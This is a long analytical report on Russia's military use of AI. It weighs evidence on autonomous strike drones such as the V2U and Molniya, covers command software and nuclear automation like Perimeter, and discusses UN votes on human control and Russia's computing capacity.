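Ukrainian accounts differ on how much autonomy this drone has. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian state, reported in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* that military intelligence believed the module could support target recognition and autonomous terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relayed a Ukrainian military official's claim that the drone identifies targets on its own. The drone also had a video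 link, so an operator could have chosen the target. Beskrestnov thought airborne relays could let Russia steer it from farther away.

Russia may have received the drone with the AI computer already installed. A Telegram channel with military ties examined pictures of the wreck and concluded that it was Iranian-made rather than a Russian-built Geran-2, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*.

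The best public evidence on the newer jet-powered Gerans concerns navigation. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons led by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes a module that Russia uses in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. When satellite navigation fails, the module locates the weapon by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored images. American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated in much the same way in the 1980s. A Geran-5 that uses this module to reach a power station is not an autonomous weapon, because a planner chose the target.

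Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the S-71M Monochrome, an air-launched missile, among the weapons that contain a Jetson module. Here too, the module alone does not show how autonomous the missile is.

### The V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead of up to about three kilograms. Its electric version has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar argues that the drone is fully autonomous, based on several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

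Ukrainian examiners found a Jetson computer module in the V2U too, and reportedly a trained object-detection network. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports the first intelligence findings, from June 2025. The drone had only one satellite-navigation module. To the examiners, this suggested that Russia had largely given up on satellite navigation and that the drone probably navigated by matching camera images to stored photographs of the terrain.

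The computer could therefore support both navigation and target recognition. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, an independent analysis, judged that the drone would recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily because few other things on a battlefield look like them. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian cars and vans, which the drone would struggle to tell from other traffic unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

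The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE (mobile network) modems that worked with Ukrainian SIM cards, so an operator could watch the video and fly the drone manually. Those from October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of external communication, so no one could have steered them or called them off after launch.

This is the best evidence for autonomy, especially together with the recognition software, because a drone that only had to reach fixed coordinates would not need to detect vehicles and people. But it applies only to the drones without modems, and Russia may have kept flying both types. Militarnyi's November 2026 article still describes the V2U as having a two-way LTE link, though it may be repeating the older findings.

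Observers have seen six or seven V2U drones flying together at staggered heights, with distinctive markings painted on their wings. When air defences hit one, the others reportedly scattered and regrouped. Bondar suggests that the drones use their cameras to recognise one another by these markings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but she acknowledges that this is an inference. Drones launched at the same time on the same route would also fly close together, and the markings could be there to help ground crews. Recovered software that searched for the markings would be much better evidence of visual coordination.

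According to a report that Bondar cites, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as a sign that they selected targets autonomously and even made decisions as a group.

The timing weakens that conclusion. The absence of a modem in October cannot prove that the May attack was autonomous, because the V2Us recovered in the two months after the attack still had modems. Operators may well have been able to control the seven drones, which might have circled while people on the ground decided what to hit. An investigator would also need to know the drones' original plan to show that they abandoned it.

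The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a database of AI incidents. A September 2025 entry, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), describes the V2U as having no communication channels and as having attacked groups of people, including at markets. That would date the change slightly earlier than Bondar does. However, AI generated the entry's summary from news coverage, so it adds little independent support.

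Overall, the late-2025 V2U probably is an autonomous weapon, while the May attack remains an open case.

### The Molniya tests over Zaporizhzhia

Stronger evidence emerged after Bondar's paper. Ukraine says Russia began testing a version of the Molniya drone in May 2026 that has a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described it on 3 July as already in mass use. Later accounts call it experimental, and nobody has published a count. On 6 July, one of these drones exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.

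The New York Times investigated the strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet, sets out why the Ukrainian examiners believe that no person made the final choice:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas. A camera on an aircraft that cannot transmit is useful only to the aircraft's own computer.
- The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals.
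- The computer was not encrypted, so examiners could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course.
- They also read the code, which they said showed the kinds of target that the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

Militarnyi adds that these categories included petrol station infrastructure, and that the drone was probably heading for propane tanks.

This case is stronger than the one for the V2U because it draws on access to the code, while much of the V2U argument depends on behaviour that people saw from the ground. But in July TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip the drone used. In August Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters two wrecks containing Nvidia modules, which largely answers that question. The Times article did not show the wreck of the drone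 that killed the three people, however, and the account of its software comes from Ukrainian examiners.

How autonomous the drone was depends on whether its crew chose a specific site or an area. Meduza reports that the operator programs a specific site, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks an object there. Militarnyi reports that the operators designated "an area or target". If they chose the station, the software only decided which part of it to hit, as a missile might aim for a particular part of a ship. If they chose an area and let the drone search for anything resembling a fuel tank, it was an autonomous weapon in the full sense. Either way, nobody could check whether people were standing next to the tanks or stop the attack if they were.

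*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) suggests that the Zaporizhzhia strike may have been Russia's first use of a drone that selects targets and detonates based entirely on its onboard AI's decisions. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia had used such a drone months earlier. The Zaporizhzhia strike is better understood as the best-documented case so far.

Maxim Kondratyev, who founded a Russian training centre for drone crews, said in Lenta.ru's *Названы два ключевых направления автономного управления дронами в России* (2026) that AI-based autonomous control was already in use, though so far only for military purposes.

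### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

An operator who flies a drone by video needs one radio link to receive its camera feed and another to steer. A jammer drowns out these signals. Both armies jam heavily, so a drone that depends on radio until impact often fails close to the target, where defences are densest.

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack after jamming breaks its link to the operator. The operator still needs the link while looking for the target, so the defender can respond by jamming further out. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but its weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry and the time it can fly. Software that also searches for the target removes the need for a link, but it means that no person chooses the target. Each of these steps makes sense to an army that wants fewer failed attacks.

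Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the antenna-free Molniya has no link to cut and no emissions to detect, so Ukrainian defenders may notice it very late. They can still shoot it down, as they did over Zaporizhzhia. The lack of a control signal also protects the drone's crew. Sokolov describes how Russian units triangulate the control signals of Ukrainian drones and then shell their operators.

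Russia has an additional reason to want drones that find their own targets. AIN notes that an army needs satellite internet such as Starlink, or a complex chain of relays, to direct drones against moving targets far behind the front. Without these, it can only attack places whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that searches an area by itself could hit moving targets without either connection. AIN also argues that cheap mass production makes errors tolerable, because even if the software were wrong a quarter of the time, Russia could compensate by launching more drones. That would make up for the errors militarily, but it would also cause more of them and endanger more people near the wrong targets.

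But a silent drone sends back no video, so its crew cannot confirm a hit or learn why an attack failed. They also cannot stop the drone when their own soldiers move into the area. These limits are a reason to expect mixed fleets for some time, with operators flying drones wherever links still work.

Removing the link is also hard to reconcile with Russia's 2025 submission to the UN, because neither an operator nor a higher control system can intervene once a V2U without a modem is in the air.

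Ukraine faces the same pressure. According to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, it has been testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August 2026, no deaths had been reported from attacks in these tests. Russian security sources told TASS that Ukrainian drones with AI often fly deep into Russia without an operator, according to Lenta.ru's *ВСУ доверили удары по России ИИ* (2026). This could mean only that the drones navigate autonomously.

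Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes him naming the V2U and the new Molniya and saying that Ukraine did not yet use such technology on a large scale. A Ukrainian official has some interest in stressing the threat, and RT has some in advertising it, but it is usually worth taking seriously when an official admits that his own side is behind.

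Neither Russia nor Ukraine has an autonomous force yet. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that a battlefield will have hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within the next few years. For arms control, the similarity between the two sides matters more than who is ahead, because neither army is likely to give up drones that work without a radio link while the other jams its radios and keeps such drones itself.

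### Where the parts come from

Russia's drones run their AI on imported electronics. Bondar searched Ukrainian military intelligence's database of foreign components, which listed more than 5,350 parts from Russian weapons in January 2026. She found 705 drone parts that could support onboard AI, including 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors, or roughly 56 percent of the total. Swiss companies ranked second in processors, with more than a fifth. Chinese companies made under 9 percent of the 705 parts.

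The figures understate China's role because they record where a manufacturer has its headquarters, and many of these parts pass through several countries before they reach Russia. Bondar identifies China as the main channel for restricted chips since 2022, with shipments from China and Hong Kong rising as direct Western exports fell. The study also counts every processor that could run AI, whether or not it did, and gives a cheap memory chip the same weight as the module that recognises targets.

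Export controls on Nvidia's Jetson module are hard to enforce because it costs only a few hundred dollars and has many civilian uses. Nvidia said that its modules "are not available in Russia" and that it would cut off any distributor who broke the rules. But *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that buyers can get them on resale markets. Tracing a module through several resellers is harder for a supplier than cutting off a known offender.

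Controls could still affect how many autonomous drones Russia fields. At the September 2025 launch rate, Russia would need about 26,000 modules a year to equip every Molniya-2. They would cost little, perhaps a million dollars a month, but customs officers and distributors would notice regular orders of that size more easily than an order for the handful needed for a test.

Controls would be less effective against simpler functions. According to AIN, hobbyist computers the size of a credit card, including Chinese ones, are enough for visual navigation and for following a target that an operator has chosen. More capable modules such as the Jetson make it practical to detect and classify targets. Blocking these modules might therefore slow Russia's move to autonomous target selection without affecting terminal guidance. However, foreign parts still reach newer weapons. In November 2026, UNITED24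 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found 93 foreign-made electronic components in one Geran-5.

None of this hardware resembles the data-centre chips used to train frontier models, so a limit on large training runs would not take any V2Us out of service. But frontier models can help people develop weapons. Anthropic, an American AI company, has reported that Russian operators hand whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, as Poda (2026) discusses in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*. Rules on who may use a frontier model could therefore affect Russian drone development in a way that a cap on training would not.

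### How a tested drone spreads through the army

In August 2024 the Defence Ministry set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies to speed up the move from autonomous drones used in single sectors to ones that every unit can order. Rubicon absorbed experienced volunteer formations. Its operators fight in a sector, work out which drones and tactics succeed, and set up local courses to teach them. When Rubicon arrived, Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes, including better Russian coordination and more attacks on Ukrainian antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) counts the centre's creation among the Russian military's most important developments of 2024 and 2025.

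Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024, and Russia officially established it in 2025 with Rubicon as its leading formation. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reported on 11 November that Russia was expanding the branch's structure and its use of strike and reconnaissance drones. Five days later, LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) described a force that Russia was building around a single digital network.

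Russia is also preparing people to staff the branch, which may get its own academy as early as 2027. The Voin Center, a state organisation that gives schoolchildren and students military training, has more than 20 regional branches and planned to start a course for future drone operators in 2026. Project Archangel, a volunteer network with training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, has taught thousands of soldiers, reservists and prospective recruits.

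Expanding Rubicon may make it less effective. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization* examines Russia's attempt to scale up its elite drone units through central command while the zone in which drones can kill widens to as much as 25 kilometres from the front. Ordinary units have fewer resources. Some contract soldiers reach the front after three weeks of training, and Bondar cites reports of inadequate equipment and inconsistent instruction at training grounds near the front.

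Poor training could make autonomy more attractive, because steering a drone by video through jamming takes practice, while the crew of an antenna-free Molniya does not have to fly it after launch. If the autonomy in the 2026 version proves reliable enough, Russia could add it to a drone it already launches by the thousand, and units with the least skilled operators would benefit most.

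## How does Russia use AI in command, and could it reach nuclear forces?

When a drone crew spots an enemy gun, it has to send the gun's position to someone who can hit it. The Defence Ministry spent two decades on a single network that would do this for all its forces, but never finished it. The ministry now puts more effort into smaller programs, some of which began outside it. AI has a modest role in these programs so far. In the nuclear forces, the public record shows old automation and an interest in AI, but no AI system that takes part in the decision to launch.

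### The network that Russia never finished

Russian officers call the network the automated command and control system for forces and weapons. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Bondar compares it to the American plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Both plans would connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of every service to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

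Luzin's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* traces the network's Soviet forerunners to the missile programme of the 1950s. Versions for aircraft, ships and ground troops followed from the 1960s, but the Soviet army had few of them and lacked the communications and reconnaissance needed to make them useful. For two decades after 1991, Russia fought its wars without relying on them.

Work on the current network began in the early 2000s with technical standards. In 2013 the ministry replaced Microsoft Windows with Astra Linux, a Russian operating system. These steps gave programmers a common foundation, but front-line units still had no working network.

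The version for those units was the Unified Tactical-Level Control System. It was meant to give officers a live picture of the battle through secure radios and onboard computers. Russia reportedly tried it in the Kavkaz exercises of 2016 and started production by 2018. In the field, its data links were unreliable, it worked with only some units, and it was vulnerable to jamming.

CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The ministry gave the work to Soviet-era institutes that are good at building missiles but poor at software. Developers often started before they knew what users needed, partly because the ministry still collected requirements on paper questionnaires. Luzin adds that officers had too little training to use the new systems and that pay was low. The ministry's main institute in the field once advertised for a researcher in applied mathematics and command systems at 30,000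 to 40,000 roubles a month, about $400 to $540.

A working network might not have sped up decisions either. In autumn 2020 the national defence centre in Moscow directly managed the move of Russian peacekeepers from their base to an airfield. Luzin warns that in a unified system, junior officers would keep passing information and responsibility for decisions up the chain until the centre was overloaded.

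### Svod and Glaz/Groza

While the ministry worked on its network, soldiers used civilian apps. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025, spyware hidden in a doctored copy of AlpineQuest sent Russian soldiers' locations and contacts to whoever had planted it. Russia's 2024 ban on Discord disrupted its own units, and many kept using the service through VPNs. By early 2025, Russian military scholars were writing that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which already had a shared battlefield map called Delta.

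Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Russia's answer, the Svod Tactical Situational Awareness Complex, in August 2025. Svod is supposed to combine reports from drones, other sensors and troops into one picture for commanders and forward units. Field trials were due that autumn, with wider production to follow. It is unclear whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of the failed tactical system. Nobody has published measurements showing whether units with Svod fire sooner after detecting a target, which would be better evidence than any announcement.

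Glaz/Groza ("Eye" and "Thunderstorm") is better documented. Its developer is unknown. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and by August 2025 drone crews and artillery batteries were using it routinely. An engagement runs as follows:

1. The drone operator searches the ground by video, decides that an object is a target and marks it with one click.
2. Glaz, which runs on the drone's remote control or a tablet, works out the coordinates and sends them to a second member of the team.
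3. Groza shows the target on a digital map and calculates the range, direction and elevation from stored firing tables.
4. The fire direction officer sends this fire mission to a gun or mortar crew, which fires.
5. The operator marks where the round landed, and Groza converts the correction into new firing data.

People decide at the first and fourth steps. The operator chooses the target, and the officer can hold the mission back. But the officer mostly has to trust the operator, because Groza receives a marked position with a calculation attached. According to CSIS, the software has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

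Little of this requires AI. A program that reads coordinates from a drone and looks up a firing table follows fixed rules. AI would matter most at the first step, where recognition software could suggest targets for the operator to confirm. Russia has the tools to build such software. A state aviation research centre developed Platform-GNS, which lets engineers train and test recognition networks and is free for defence companies. A special version identifies ground targets from the air and runs on Russian processors.

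Russia is also collecting drone footage that developers can use to train recognition software. In 2025 Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy. It links each operator's footage to a personal identification number, which makes it harder for crews to inflate their results. Instructors use it to follow each pilot's progress.

If software starts proposing targets, drone operators may approve whatever it recommends, as Glukhov feared. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports from Gaza that people approved some AI-supported targeting decisions in as little as 20 seconds. Luzin expects some Russian officers to make the opposite mistake and ignore the computer because they think its designers do not understand combat.

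Russia's long-term plans are ambiguous. According to a 2021 CNA study summarised in Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network*, the ministry expected a future system to find targets and assign missile strikes "without human intervention". The more recent military writing that CSIS reviewed gives AI a supporting role and leaves decisions to the commander. Both describe intentions for a network that does not exist yet.

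### Why AI can advise a gunner before it can advise a general

Russian military specialists have rated their own technology on NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have only observed a basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea could work, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. The specialists put image, sound and other signal processing at levels 6 to 9, and language processing at levels 1 to 3.

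The scale measures maturity, not accuracy, so a target recogniser could reach level 9 and still make frequent mistakes that an army is willing to accept. The range of 6 to 9 also covers both prototypes and software in daily use, so it does not show how much of the technology has reached the troops.

The gap matters more the higher an officer's rank. A mortar crew needs coordinates, which software can extract from video, but a general works mainly with text, such as orders, intelligence summaries and supply reports. Software that recognises tanks cannot explain why two neighbouring brigades' reports contradict each other. According to one Russian analysis, drafting, presenting and approving documents takes up more than 55 percent of the time commanders spend planning and carrying out missions.

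Russian planners want AI to help generals make decisions as well as handle paperwork. Their design for the automated network includes an "intelligent" component that would forecast how far and how fast an advance would go and what losses it would bring. It would then set out alternative courses of action for both sides, from which the commander would choose. These forecasts would depend on honest reports and on the kind of text that current military tools handle worst. Luzin describes distrust between ranks as an obstacle to military AI, and a model trained on flattering reports would produce overly optimistic forecasts.

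Commercial language models have made the technical part of this problem easier. By mid-2025, more than a third of Russian AI job advertisements mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers. An army could use the same method to search thousands of orders. Russian companies build these systems with domestic models like GigaChat and YandexGPT, or with open-weight models like Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA, whose published parameters anyone can run and adapt. A headquarters could run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending secrets to a supplier.

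It is less clear how far the military has adopted language models. CSIS says in its summary that Russian developers already adapt open-weight models for military use, but in its detailed discussion it describes language models in command as a likely next step. It found no certified military language tool in operational use. Platform-GNS was due to add support for language models in 2025 and 2026, but there is no public evidence from 2026 that a Russian headquarters relies on one to plan operations.

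The low rating therefore probably fairly describes what officers may use with secret documents, but it understates what an officer or a volunteer engineer could do with a downloaded model and a good computer. Glaz/Groza also spread from outside the ministry, so language models are more likely to reach Russian staffs first through informal use.

### Perimeter and Poseidon

Russia's nuclear forces have used automation for decades. The best-known example is Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union put it on duty in 1985 so that its missiles could still retaliate if an American strike killed the leadership. The journalist David Hoffman reconstructed how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it:

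1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on and so gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the leadership and the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
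5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly.

Soviet engineers tested the last step in November 1984, when a signal from a command rocket launched an intercontinental missile from another site. According to Hoffman, Soviet leaders also considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but rejected it.

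Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, checks a short list of conditions that its designers chose and does not learn, so it is not AI. The officers in the bunker make the final decision, but they would be under enormous pressure to launch if the leadership were silent and the sensors had detected explosions.

Less is known about Perimeter's current state. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it, without explaining how. Claims that AI now runs Perimeter, or that it can launch without anyone's consent, are speculation.

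Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning of attack might feel forced to launch before the missiles arrive. With the system on, he can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. This depends on the sensors working and the officers staying calm. The argument is also stronger if the enemy knows the system exists, but the Soviet Union kept it secret.

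Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 as a weapon with intercontinental range that American missile defences could not stop. In October 2025 he said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor.

Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the Poseidon torpedo must steer itself for most of its voyage when running deep. It could navigate by measuring its own motion, as submarines and cruise missiles have long done, towards a port that planners chose before launch. This makes it autonomous in navigation but not in choosing its target. Russia has not said whether Poseidon's software can do more, such as choose a route around defences.

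At 100 kilometres an hour, the Poseidon torpedo would need two and a half days to travel 6,000 kilometres, while an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. A war could end while the torpedo was still on its way, and it is not publicly known whether Russia could call it back.

AI is more likely to enter nuclear forces through warning and planning than through the launch order. The 2021 CNA study found that the Russian military saw AI and autonomy as key to keeping its deterrent credible, including by improving early warning, preserving its ability to strike back and defeating American missile defences. This is evidence of what officers wanted at the time, but it doesn't show whether they have installed such systems.

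Even AI that only interprets warning data could affect a launch decision. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the computer and reported a false alarm. A better classifier might have avoided that mistake, but an officer who had seen it perform well for years might be less willing to doubt it when it was wrong.

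### What Moscow has promised about nuclear launch

Under the nuclear deterrence policy that Putin approved in November 2024, the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. The policy contains no commitment about what software may do before or after that decision. The other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made statements specifically about human control.

| State | Public position | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
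|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision (2022); human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with China, 2024) | Against |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, 2024) | Abstained |
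| Russia | The president decides; no matching pledge on AI | Against |

The statements differ in scope. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans would keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could honour that while letting AI produce the warning its president acts on. The British and French wording also covers the actions that inform a decision.

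In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which is non-binding. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use on their own. It took note of the American, Chinese, British and French statements and called for similar ones.

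The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) also records separate votes on two paragraphs. One, on the technical flaws of AI, including hallucinations, received only 104 votes in favor. Eight states opposed the other, on discussing the subject again the next year.

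Russia explained its vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 30 October. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called it "counterproductive" to separate the nuclear uses of AI from wider strategic stability, meaning whether either side could gain by striking first. He wanted mainly nuclear-armed states to discuss such sensitive matters. He also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what AI or human control means.

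The point about definitions has some merit, since people could reasonably disagree about whether an officer who acts on a machine's warning is in control. But the lack of definitions does not explain why Russia could not make a short pledge of its own, as China and the United States did without defining either term. Mexico, which proposed the resolution, also pointed out that it created no new process and cost nothing.

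The vote is weak evidence that Russia wants machines to launch its missiles, since three of the other states that voted against had already promised human control. Russia's lack of such a pledge is somewhat more informative. Moscow may simply not want to make a concession outside a wider agreement. It may also want Americans to be unsure how much of Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", is automatic, because that makes the system more frightening as a threat. Former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked "Dead Hand" in July 2025 during a public quarrel with President Donald Trump. No Russian official has given this uncertainty as a reason for not making a pledge.

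The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. Separately, at a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Russia and the other eight nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

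### Could foreign AI threaten Russia's deterrent?

Russia deters a nuclear attack by making sure some of its weapons would survive one. Many of its land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the United States knows. Others travel on trucks, which leave their bases in a crisis and hide in forests. The trucks are important because an attacker cannot target them in advance, though Russia also has missile submarines.

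AI could make Russia's mobile missile launchers easier to find. Satellites, drones and listening stations collect far more material than analysts can examine. Software could search it all for launchers, learn the habits of their escorts and predict where they will go next. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making such forces more vulnerable. An attacker who could destroy most of Russia's missiles might then hope that missile defences would stop the rest.

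However, finding most of the launchers would not be enough. Suppose Russia had 100 of them in the forests and an attacker had a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. About five would survive, and with four warheads each they could strike 20 targets. Even at 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 percent. This calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which favors Russia, because a sensor that sees through one camouflage net would probably see through the rest.

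Russia can respond by building decoys, moving launchers more often, jamming sensors and relying more on submarines. Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could also help the side that is hiding, by making deception more convincing. A system trained to recognise launchers may also fail against a decoy unlike anything in its training data.

AI could shorten the time an attacker needs to find targets and plan strikes, though it cannot make missiles fly faster. This would leave Russia with less warning before a launch. Russian leaders might then keep their forces on higher alert, give more people launch authority or automate more of the response. Any of these steps would raise the risk of a launch by mistake.

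Russia could take these measures even if the threat were imaginary. In a 2018 RAND study, Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on its actual capabilities. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian military authors already tend to see AI as a threat to nuclear deterrence. American secrecy does little to reassure them.

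Moscow therefore has a stake in how other countries use AI, even if it trains no advanced models itself. A promise that humans will control American launches would not address its fear of a disarming strike, since a human can order one. A limit on the largest training runs would address only part of that fear, because much of the software that finds trucks in satellite images is small and specialised. More capable general models could still add to the danger by helping to design better sensors or by combining their results.

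Russia would also struggle to verify any limit on image analysis, because American analysts could do that work unseen in an ordinary data centre. It could more easily count the missiles and interceptors that would use the results. This may be partly why its diplomats insist on discussing nuclear AI together with strategic stability, which for Moscow has long included American missile defences and long-range precision weapons.

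## How far is Russia from the frontier of AI?

Russian companies train their own language models, but nobody in Russia trains a frontier one. In December 2025 a government-created unit at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to Sokolov. Russia is furthest behind in chips and money and much closer in models, partly because Russian developers can start from models that foreign companies publish.

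### What one exaflop would buy

The 2024 update of Russia's national AI strategy set a target of raising the combined speed of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflop in 2022 to 1 exaflop by 2030. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* describes this as a ten-fold increase, but the two figures imply nearly fourteen-fold.

A one-exaflop machine performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, so in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at full speed it would perform about 8.6×10²⁴. Training runs never reach full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the total is about 3.5×10²⁴.

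Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ operations. By that estimate, all the computing power Russia plans to have in 2030 would take about 40 years to repeat the run, which the American company finished in 2025. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, since the compute used to train leading models had been growing by a factor of four or five each year.

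But the result depends on numerical precision, which descriptions of the target usually leave out. Scientists who simulate weather or nuclear explosions mostly calculate with 64-bit numbers, while AI developers train models with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which the same chip processes many times faster. An exaflop of 64-bit arithmetic therefore requires a much bigger machine than an exaflop of 16-bit arithmetic.

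The government appears to have counted in 64-bit operations, because its starting figure closely matches a 64-bit total. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test, and the seven Russian machines on its November 2022 list have a combined score of 0.0737 exaflop, almost exactly the starting figure. A 16-bit count also seems unlikely given Russia's hardware. Yandex's three supercomputers alone contain nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, which can together perform about 1.2 exaflops at 16 bits. By that count, Russia would already have met its 2030 target when the government set it.

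On chips like Nvidia's H100, 16-bit arithmetic is roughly 15 to 30 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, depending on which of the chip's circuits one counts. That changes the result considerably:

| How the target counts operations | Speed for AI training in 2030 | 100 days at 40% use | Share of Grok 4's estimated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 exaflop | 3.5×10²⁴ | Under 1% |
| 64-bit (more likely) | 15 to 30 exaflops | 5×10²⁵ to 1×10²⁶ | 10 to 20% |

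Even the better case assumes that Russia could pool every machine for one job, though the machines belong to several companies and universities, and a large training run needs chips close together on a very fast network.

Russia's computing target looks small next to what others already have. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an older Russian plan for supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each. One such machine would provide about half an exaflop at 64-bit precision, so Russia could meet its national target with two of them, or 20,000 to 30,000 chips. xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis in 2025. In November 2026, CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s and have more memory, were held up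 in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import. That is at least six times the number of chips Russia would need to meet its target.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's machines, but no plausible correction for the missing machines would bring Russia near either country.

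### The models that Russia has

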